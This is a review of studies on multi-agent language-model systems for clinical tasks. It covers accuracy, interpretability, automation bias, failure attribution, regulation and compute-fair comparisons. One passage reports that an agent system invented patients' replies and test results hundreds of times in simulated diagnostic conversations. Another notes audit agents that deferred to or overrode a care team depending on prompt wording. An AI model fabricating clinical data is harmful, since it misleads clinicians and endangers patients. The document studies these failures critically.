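Many papers report interpretability as a rating, which may have little to do with whether anyone finds a mistake. In *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning*, Ye, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system that estimates PHQ-8 totals from interview transcripts in four stages. A perception agent summarises the symptoms, a knowledge agent retrieves psychiatric criteria, a reasoning agent proposes a score with a rationale, and an audit agent checks the result against the transcript and can revise it. Because the work is split by stage, no agent is responsible for a single symptom such as sleep or appetite.

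With the model Qwen2.5, the framework lowered the mean absolute error on 37 test interviews from 5.35 points to 5.02. It also beat single prompts on interpretability in 91.4% of comparisons.

The single prompt had neither the retrieved criteria nor the final check. When Ye and colleagues removed both from their framework, leaving only perception and reasoning, its error was 5.33, almost the same as the single prompt's. A single prompt that asked the model to reason step by step had an error of 5.18. Separating perception from reasoning therefore seems to have done almost nothing to reduce error by itself.

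The interpretability result is harder to assess. Ye and colleagues define interpretability as whether the reasoning refers to evidence from the transcript and the retrieved psychiatric knowledge. This put the single prompt at a disadvantage, because it had no retrieved knowledge to refer to. They mention a manual review of "a subset of cases" but don't give the number of cases, the reviewers' qualifications, or whether the reviewers knew which system had produced each output. The confidence interval for the win rate, 87.2% to 94.8%, is about as wide as 200 independent comparisons would produce. But there were only 37 interviews, so many of the comparisons must have involved the same patients, and the interval is probably too narrow.

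In another of the paper's comparisons, the hallucination rate, the share of cases with unsupported claims, fell from 29.7% under direct prompting to 7.6% under the framework. The error figures beside these rates appear to come from different base models. The 5.42 for direct prompting matches the result for LLaMA-3.1, while the 5.18 for step-by-step prompting and the 5.02 for the framework match the results for Qwen2.5. Direct prompting with Qwen2.5 had an error of 5.35. The hallucination rates may mix models in the same way, and if so, some of the apparent improvement would come from changing the model.

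Ye and colleagues report no test in which a clinician used the outputs to look for errors, or in which someone edited a symptom summary to see whether the score changed. The audit agent does this checking instead, and such agents can be very sensitive to their instructions. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* tested two agents on blood culture orders. The first agent consistently agreed with the care team when it was told that it was evaluating their orders. The second overrode the first in nearly all cases when its prompt warned that the first might make errors. After the researchers rewrote both prompts to ask only whether the patient met fixed criteria, the agents recognised 77.4% of the appropriate orders but only 36.1% of the inappropriate ones.

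### Experts rate explanations of vital signs

Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series*, describe Vivaldi, a system whose agents copy the roles in an emergency department. A triage agent computes safety scores, a doctor agent forms hypotheses, a consultant criticises them, a coder runs calculations and draws charts, and a synthesiser writes the explanation. In 109 reviews, six clinical experts rated explanations that either Vivaldi or a single prompt had produced from real patients' records. The last row of the table comes from a separate test of how well the models assigned the patients' triage level.

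| Measure, 0 to 100 | Thinking models, single prompt | Thinking models, agents | Other models, single prompt | Other models, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 95.5 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 97.4 |
| Justification | 93.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 96.2 |
| Factuality | 88.6 | 83.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Trust | 90.9 | 83.3 | 90.7 | 93.6 |
| Triage level (F1) | 61.0 | 64.6 | 40.7 | 65.4 |

Gabrielli and colleagues conclude that the agents' structure helps models that don't reason at length on their own and can distract those that do. The evidence for this is thin because, judging from the published percentages, each model received only 7 to 13 reviews under each method. Changing one expert's answer from "yes" to "no" would have moved a model's score by 8 to 14 points.

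For the thinking models, the explanations got worse ratings while the triage levels became more accurate. The single prompts received trust scores of about 91, yet in the triage test they identified none of the patients in the most urgent category, while the agents identified 30%. Experts' opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch.

### What clinicians do with the outputs

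A direct test would show clinicians the same labels, some of them wrong, with and without the feature verdicts, and compare how many wrong labels they accepted. No published study of clinical feature agents appears to have done this. Studies of other kinds of AI advice give some idea of what to expect.

The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures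 were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the size of the effect may differ with a real product.

Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced this benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

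The first of these reviews of explanations also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to verify. This suggests that they may defer too readily to negative feature verdicts, which are harder to check than positive verdicts with quotations.

Clinicians use details when a system offers them. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), specialists in kidney disease and obstetrics used a tool that displayed a patient's risk over time and the importance of each feature. They moved along the timeline to inspect particular data points instead of simply accepting the prediction. Accuracy was 10% higher with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.619), and the time per case barely changed. The study therefore doesn't show that inspecting the evidence helped the specialists catch more errors.

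*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, a 2025 case study, similarly observed that clinicians who assess videos of infants for signs of cerebral palsy came to trust a model by comparing its output with their own assessments, for example on a graph of the predicted risk for each five seconds of video. The developers had expected them to want technical explanations of the model instead. A feature verdict allows the same kind of comparison, but a doctor who has missed a stiff neck will be reassured that the meningismus agent missed it too.

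The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which was done in practice, had less alarming results than the mammogram experiment. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't (F1 0.57), which suggests that physicians were not copying its text. But this comparison doesn't show whether they rejected the chatbot's mistakes.

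Doctors may also ignore correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. The physicians with the model spent 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that was not statistically significant.

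Reviewing every feature would probably take longer. If a doctor needs ten seconds to check each verdict, checking seven adds more than a minute per patient. The system's delay also matters in an emergency department. Gabrielli and colleagues' agents took 5 to 14 times as long as a single prompt, and with GPT-5.2 they averaged nearly eight minutes.

People can save time by reviewing only the doubtful cases. *Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* tested this on screening research papers, using the model's confidence and the agreement between agents to choose about 20% of the items for human review. Overall accuracy rose from 83.6% to 94.6%, but the calculation assumed that people would answer every item they reviewed correctly. The mammogram readers would not have met that standard, and this kind of filter also misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

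### Second looks at disagreements

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, used a model's written reasoning when they asked an expert to re-examine cases where the model and human reviewers had disagreed. Their system looks for signs of cognitive decline in clinical notes. According to *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), by CLAI, the laboratory that built it, five agents work together like clinicians in a case conference. Only one, the specialist, judges the notes. Two others study its missed cases and false alarms, and summarising agents turn their suggestions into a better prompt. The study is therefore about automatic prompt-writing and provides no evidence about giving each clinical feature its own agent.

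On the tuning data, the automatic method reached an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for prompts that experts had refined. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports that the experts' prompts did better on separate data, with an F1 of 0.81 compared with 0.74 for the automatic method. CLAI's headline that the agents "outperform human prompt engineering" holds only for the tuning data.

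Sensitivity fell from 0.91 on the tuning data to 0.62 on the separate data. CLAI attributes this to the change from a balanced dataset to one with a realistic share of positive cases. But sensitivity is calculated only from the positive cases, so a change in their share can't lower it by itself. More likely, the positive cases in the second dataset were harder, or the prompt fitted the tuning notes too closely.

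The independent expert re-examined 16 apparent misses and agreed with the model on seven. A sensitivity of 0.62 with 16 misses implies about 42 positive cases, of which the model found 26. Relabelling the seven as negative would raise sensitivity to 26 out of 35, or 0.74. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* reports that the expert agreed with the model in 58% of all disagreements.

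These figures favour the model in two ways. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* points out that the original reviewers had the complete medical records, whereas the model had only the notes. Its answer could therefore be reasonable given the notes and still be wrong about the patient. The expert also re-examined only disagreements, which could raise the model's score but never lower it. Cases where the model and the reviewers had made the same mistake were still counted as correct. A fairer review would include a random sample of the agreed cases and hide both earlier answers from the expert.

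Re-review has been more clearly useful for finding out why a system fails. At Mass General Brigham, it showed that the model tended to miss concerns that appeared only in a list of problems, without a description. In *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections*, a model's classifications differed from those of infection specialists in 17 of 40 cases. The researchers traced 11 of these disagreements to chart information the model had not received. When they supplied it, the model corrected 10 of those 11 answers. Re-review can also expose errors in the reference standard. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, 35 of the model's apparent false positives were human errors.

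In all three studies, researchers examined the errors afterwards and had time to compare many cases. The studies are therefore better evidence that stored outputs help developers or auditors than that they help a doctor assessing one patient during a busy shift.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

An auditor may want software to find the faulty agent, a task researchers call failure attribution. The software is usually given the record of a failed run and must identify the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have let the system succeed, and the agent that took that step.

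Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a collection of failed runs called Who&When. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assembled 220 failures with more complete records. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also used Who&When. Their method traces information backwards from the failure, selects up to four suspect steps and uses a model to judge which repair would have prevented the failure.

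| Study | Test set | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | 220 failures with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically assembled systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The methods have improved, but at best they find the right step half the time. The most recent gain on the hand-built system was only 3.45 percentage points over the previous best method, or two of the system's 58 runs. People also find the task difficult. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement.

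When Chen, Wang and colleagues removed each agent's inputs from the record but kept its outputs, accuracy on the step fell from 30% to 19%. An orchestrated headache system should therefore store the prompt and note that each agent received, as well as its verdict.

Seven feature agents with fixed code should be much easier to audit than the systems in these tests, whose agents use tools and exchange messages over as many as 130 steps. A reviewer can check each verdict separately against the note, then use the code to find which incorrect verdict changed the label.

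*Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns responsibility for a failure to a verifier that should have caught an earlier mistake, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed it. By the same principle, if a hospital makes the doctor the verifier, the doctor who approved the meningismus agent's verdict, rather than the agent, is responsible for a missed stiff neck. That is hard to justify if the doctor had no practical way to find the error.

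### What US and EU rules require

Under both US and EU law, it matters whether professionals can review a system's output. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device in the US. One condition is that the software must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Feature verdicts with quotations could help a product meet that condition. But if the model that assigns the final label may have ignored those verdicts, it would be harder to argue that they show the basis for the label.

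The EU's AI Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the result. Neither law requires a separate verdict for each clinical feature or sets a minimum share of wrong labels that reviewers must catch.

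## Whether the gains survive a fair comparison

Seven feature agents make seven calls, while the single-model baseline makes one. If the agents do better, the reason may be the split, the extra computation, the fuller definitions or the time someone spent on the prompts. A study has to hold six things equal before it can attribute a difference to the split.

| What must be equal | How an inequality can create a gain | How it can hide one |
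|---|---|---|
| Case text | The agents can request parts of the record that the single call never receives. | An orchestrator sends each agent a summary that omits the decisive line. |
| Clinical definitions | Only the agents get a full definition of each feature. | The single call gets the guideline, and each agent gets only the name of its feature. |
| Retrieved material | Only the agents can search the literature. | The search returns irrelevant passages that distract the agents. |
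| Base model | The agents run on a stronger model. | One weak model in the system loses information that the others need. |
| Total computation | Seven calls reason for longer than one. | A token limit divided by seven cuts the agents off before they answer. |
| Effort spent on prompts | Researchers revise the agents' prompts many times and write the baseline's once. | The agents inherit wording that someone tuned for a single call. |

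The headache study gave both designs the same definitions but not the same computation. Ye and colleagues' depression framework retrieved psychiatric criteria that its single-prompt baseline lacked. RAND's setup instead gave the advantage to the single rubric, which people had written, while a model had written the decomposed one.

### Counting the computation

Asking the same model several times and taking a vote can raise accuracy without dividing the work among agents. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison should record: thinking tokens (the text a model generates while it reasons), total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Two designs rarely match on all six, so *PACE* credits a multi-agent system with a gain over a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resources. There is no gain if a baseline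 did at least as well without using more of them.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single call and the study also reported a baseline that sampled the model repeatedly. Against that baseline, 53 of the 123 gains disappeared. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, for example, debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single run but about 3 points less accurate than a plain vote.

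PACE counts a system as multi-agent only if at least one call reads another's output. Feature agents that send their verdicts to fixed code don't meet that definition and fall in the same class as repeated sampling. Most of the evidence against multi-agent systems concerns agents that exchange messages. It applies to a design in which a model reads the seven verdicts and writes the label, but much less to one in which fixed code combines the verdicts of seven isolated calls.

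### Equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and several kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. Each question, drawn from FRAMES or MuSiQue, requires linking several facts, such as which university a novelist attended and when it was founded. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

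In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps, one agent handled each step and passed on its result, and a final call gave the answer. In the parallel team, agents worked on separate subtasks at the same time. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and both collections.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
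|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at the 100-token limit is partly an artefact, because Gemini does not follow the limit strictly. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported number of thinking tokens was 84 for the single agent and 320 for the sequential team. The team answered 39.3% of questions correctly and the single agent 30.8%.

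Token use also differed at the higher limits, because the study capped thinking but didn't require the models to reach the cap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used about 1,700 and scored 33.8%, while debate used about 4,400 and scored 35.4%. When the prompt told the single agent to weigh several interpretations before answering, it used 3,000 tokens and scored 36.9%, so in this case longer thinking helped at least as much as adding a second debater. In most of the other comparisons, the single agent used fewer tokens than the teams and did as well, which is enough to rule out a gain under the PACE rule.

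### What messages can and cannot add

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents pass on. The agents produce M from C, so a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, applies:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone who has C can generate the same messages M and then apply whatever rule the last agent would have applied, so the best possible use of C can't have a higher error rate than the best possible use of M.

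Seven yes/no verdicts contain less information about a patient than the note does. This loss doesn't matter if the reference label is by definition a count of symptoms, but it may if the label is a specialist's overall opinion.

The theorem assumes an ideal reader, but real models use long inputs imperfectly. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that a team can outperform a single agent that uses its context poorly. The headache study's single models may have had this problem, since they missed more flags once the prompt held seven definitions.

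To test the prediction, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3-30B's own reasoning text and left the question intact, according to the paper's appendix. The sequential team did better than the single agent when they masked 70% of the words or replaced 70% with random ones. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, which is the condition most like a long hospital record. But even this result is weak evidence about untidy notes, because the question itself was undamaged.

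Messages can also help when agents start with different evidence, for instance if one reads the nursing notes and another reads the scan report. The agents still have to share and use that evidence. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, agents that each held part of the evidence debated a question with four options and scored below chance. Feature agents all receive the same note, so they have no private evidence to share.

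Multi-hop questions also differ from feature classification in other ways. Each step of such a question needs the previous answer, so an early error spoils the later steps, whereas a verdict on papilloedema doesn't depend on the verdict on meningismus. The parallel team most closely resembles feature agents, but its planner had to split questions into independent subtasks even though their parts depend on one another. The questions also test recall of world knowledge more than close reading, and a single right-or-wrong score can't distinguish missed findings from false alarms. The warning about computation still applies to clinical work.

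### The same checklist, divided

The closest test of the split itself comes from finance. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had models check 300 synthetic credit memos against six written requirements, such as that all statements of income agree. One agent checked all six in a single call. In the team version, three agents on the same model checked two requirements each, with identical wording, no assigned roles and no orchestrator. Liu also ran the single agent three times to match the team's number of calls. Because a program wrote the memos, Liu knew which requirements each one violated and could measure false alarms on checks with nothing to find, which the headache study could not do.

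Each cell below gives the share of defects caught, then the share of clean checks that raised a false alarm.

| Model | One call | Team of three | Three calls, majority | Three calls, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 58.9% / 14.0% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 84.0% / 4.8% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 84.3% / 0.3% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
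| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 99.7% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.1% |

On the three weaker models, the team caught more defects but also raised more false alarms, and the two effects nearly cancelled when both kinds of error were weighted equally. On both Claude models, calling a single agent three times and flagging a defect if any call found it gave a better balance than the team did. The Qwen figures are harder to interpret because the repeated calls used a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied.

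A small rise in each feature's false-alarm rate matters under an "any one present" rule. If seven red-flag agents made independent errors at Haiku's rates, a rise from 1.3% to 2.5% per feature would increase the share of flag-free patients with a false alarm from about 9% to 16%. A hospital might accept that if missed bleeds are harmful enough. By Liu's calculation, when 1% of checks have a defect, a miss must count as 22 to 77 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the model, before the team beats one call. With defects in 2% of checks, the team was never the best option at any weight up to 200, because a rule applied to three single-agent calls always did better.

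Many of the extra false alarms occurred because the agents could not see each other's requirements. One agent flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance to the applicant's income, because it had not received the requirement that covers such sums. The thunderclap agent could make the same mistake when a note describes the worst headache of the patient's life. Listing the other agents' requirements in each prompt, for context only, cut false alarms from 2.5% to 1.3% on Haiku and from 1.3% to 0.3% on Sonnet, but the Haiku team then caught slightly fewer defects.

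All the figures above come from prompts with an instruction to decide each requirement once and move on, and the result depends on that instruction. In a test on 100 memos without it in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 27B team caught almost no more defects than a single call, and its false-alarm rate was 12 points higher. The memos are also short, and 37% of the checks had a defect, far more than a clinic would see.

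### Clinical systems with small gains

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, an open-source system that plans, searches the web and runs code. OpenManus ran on Llama-4, which the study also tested alone. One task was to diagnose 214 simulated patients by questioning them.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Tokens per patient | Seconds per patient |
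|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32.2 |
| OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| OpenManus with a medical prompt | 56.5% | 142,316 | 54.6 |
| OpenManus with a medical prompt that encourages tool use | 60.3% | 168,957 | 68.9 |

None of the agent versions differed significantly from Llama-4. The agent structure alone added nothing, and the modest gain came with a prompt that told the system to act as a physician's assistant and included worked examples. Llama-4 ran without examples, so part of the gain may come from the prompt. On 862 hard exam questions, OpenManus significantly outperformed Llama-4 (30.3% to 23.2%), but it used about 100 times as many tokens and could search the web.

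The agents also invented patients' replies and test results. The final version did so 461 times in the 214 conversations, and inventions that its filter missed affected the diagnosis in 36% of the conversations. The paper reports that 89.9% of hallucinations were resolved, a figure that compares those remaining in the final version with those the first version produced. By the published counts for both sets of simulated patients, the final version's filter blocked 814 of 986 inventions, or 83%. Diagnoses in the affected conversations were no less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the inventions led the agents to gather more information.

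In *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Almasoud (2026) compared four arrangements of GPT-5.1 on 302 published cases, giving half marks for a closely related disease. A single call scored 48.5%. A hierarchy of resident, senior resident and attending physician scored 50.0%, and a panel of three specialists with a chairman scored 49.8%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the hierarchy's 1.5-point lead over the single call equals fewer than five fully correct cases, and the teams made three or four calls per case, compared with one for the baseline.

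The fourth arrangement, a debate, scored 27.3%, a loss far larger than the best arrangement's gain. Its critic was instructed to find contradictions however strong the diagnosis was, so the judge often rejected correct answers.

*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Cedar, a staged pipeline that predicted complications in young people with diabetes and cited the chart values behind each prediction. Cedar clearly outperformed trained statistical models, but single calls to the same language model were about as good at separating the patients who developed complications from those who did not. The stages seem to have contributed more to producing a checkable record than to accuracy. Checking that record was of limited use, because when two specialists read only Cedar's evidence and reasoning,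 at least one repeated its mistake in 29 of 31 cases it had got wrong.

Results outside medicine are similarly mixed. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven configurations on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1 and found gains on some tasks and losses on others. It compared complete systems, so its results can't show whether the number of agents caused the gains or losses.

### Large gains and their baselines

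*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking improvement. A medical model with 7 billion parameters correctly diagnosed 24.0% of 915 difficult cases by itself and 60.1% inside a five-stage pipeline, compared with 50.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pipeline extracts the facts, retrieves literature, proposes about four diagnoses, compares them using exact quotations from the case, and picks one.

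Bayeshi and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the model, attribute the 36-point gain to workflow design alone. But the pipeline could also search more than 200 million scholarly records and a library of diagnostic hints, while the model by itself could search neither. They did not test the pipeline's stages without these sources. They describe the hints as not specific to any disease, yet the printed examples name diagnoses, and one lists a rare overlap of three blistering diseases that nearly matches a benchmark case they discuss elsewhere. If the library drew on cases like those in the test, some of the gain came from something closer to looking up the answer.

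They also ran the pipeline on ten cases that GPT-5.2 had got wrong and ten that it had got right. The pipeline solved eight of the first group and all ten of the second. Those rates would imply an overall accuracy of at least 80%, well above the pipeline's measured 60%, so the samples must have been unusually favourable. Running GPT-5.2 inside the pipeline would show whether the workflow helps a strong model, but they leave that to future work.

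*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) reports an average quality score of 1.797 out of 2 for several agents and 1.695 for one (p = 0.027). Each of the 120 questions combined several requests, such as reviewing a blood pressure trend and suggesting lifestyle changes. A question needed 2.3 specialist agents on average, but the single-agent arm could run only one, and the final editing step could not fill in what was missing. For most questions, the single agent therefore had to handle a part it wasn't built for. A fair baseline would have been a single call with the whole question and all the relevant records and documents.

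Answers from several agents were a third longer than answers from one agent and cost twice as much. Two evaluators preferred them in about two-thirds of all comparisons, but when the answers were of similar length, one evaluator preferred them in only 13 of 22 comparisons and the other in 11. Critical failures, such as invented values, were about equally common, occurring in 16 answers from several agents and 18 from one.

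A comparison can match the number of calls and still be uninformative. In *CARE-AD* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents in the roles of medical specialists read patients' histories to predict Alzheimer's disease ten years before diagnosis. When each method used six calls, the agents were right 53% of the time, compared with 43% for repeated sampling of a single model and 45% for repeated self-revision. But 3,627 of the 4,627 patients were controls, so always answering "no" would have been right 78% of the time. The agents correctly identified 38% of the future cases and 57% of the controls, slightly worse than chance. Reversing the simplest baseline's answers would have correctly identified 75% of the cases and 74% of the controls, which suggests that something was wrong with its prompt or scoring. Because all the methods did worse than chance, their ranking is little help in deciding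 how to organise agents.

### Stronger base models

If a model already misses few findings, splitting the task among agents can recover little, but it can still add false alarms. The memo study fits this pattern. The team caught more defects with the three models that missed some, but with Sonnet 5.5, which missed almost none, it only added false alarms. Tran and Kiela compared several Gemini versions without a token limit and found that better models improved both the single agent and the sequential team, with the single agent usually slightly ahead. In the headache study, however, the two largest models gained the most from the split, though all the models were small and none came close to solving the task.

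No study discussed here ran feature agents on patients' notes with the strongest models of late 2026. Liu used Claude Opus 5.5 only to check the labels, and Kim and colleagues used it and GPT-6 Sol only to judge answers that weaker models had written. Rao and Callison-Burch compared separate and joint calls using inexpensive models from 2026. Sonnet's near-perfect score on short memos doesn't show that a strong model would do as well on long hospital records, where it could miss more.

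### An experiment that would isolate the split

Five designs would judge the same headache notes with the same base model, definitions and reasoning instructions.

| Design | Calls per note | How it reaches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only call | 1 | the model states it |
| Itemised single call | 1 | code applies the rule to seven verdicts |
| Repeated itemised calls | 3 or 4 | a vote on each feature, then code |
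| Feature agents | 7 | code applies the rule to seven verdicts |
| Feature agents with an orchestrator | 1, plus the agents it lists | code, with unlisted features counted as "no" |

The token count determines how many repeated calls to compare against. Suppose a note has 1,500 tokens, each definition 200, and each verdict with its reason 150. Seven feature agents use 7 × 1,850 = 12,950 tokens, and one itemised call covering all seven features uses 1,500 + 1,400 + 1,050 = 3,950. Three itemised calls use 11,850 tokens and four use 15,800. Under the PACE rule, the feature agents have to beat four calls to show a gain over repeated sampling. If three calls do as well as the agents, there is no gain. The researchers should fix the voting threshold in advance on separate notes, because "any of three" and "two of three" give very different rates of false alarms.

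Each design should get the same number of practice notes and prompt revisions. Each should also run with both short and full definitions, because the two designs in the headache study did best with different prompts. Readers could then compare the designs using the same definitions, and using whichever definitions work best for each.

The notes must include ordinary headaches to measure false alarms. Suppose the feature agents raise a false alarm for 16% of these patients and the repeated calls for 9%, and the two designs disagree on 17% of the patients. With 400 ordinary headaches, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point difference runs from about 3 to 11 points. With 90, the interval would include zero.

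The study also needs enough positive cases of each feature to score it reliably. If an agent detects 80 of 100 cases of neck stiffness, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Two specialists should label the notes independently, and the study should keep a record of their disagreements.

If the feature agents beat a single itemised call but not repeated itemised calls, extra computation is enough to explain the gain. If they also beat the repeated calls at the same false-alarm rate, the gain comes from splitting the classification. The verdicts from all seven agents also show which true and false flags the orchestrator would have removed.
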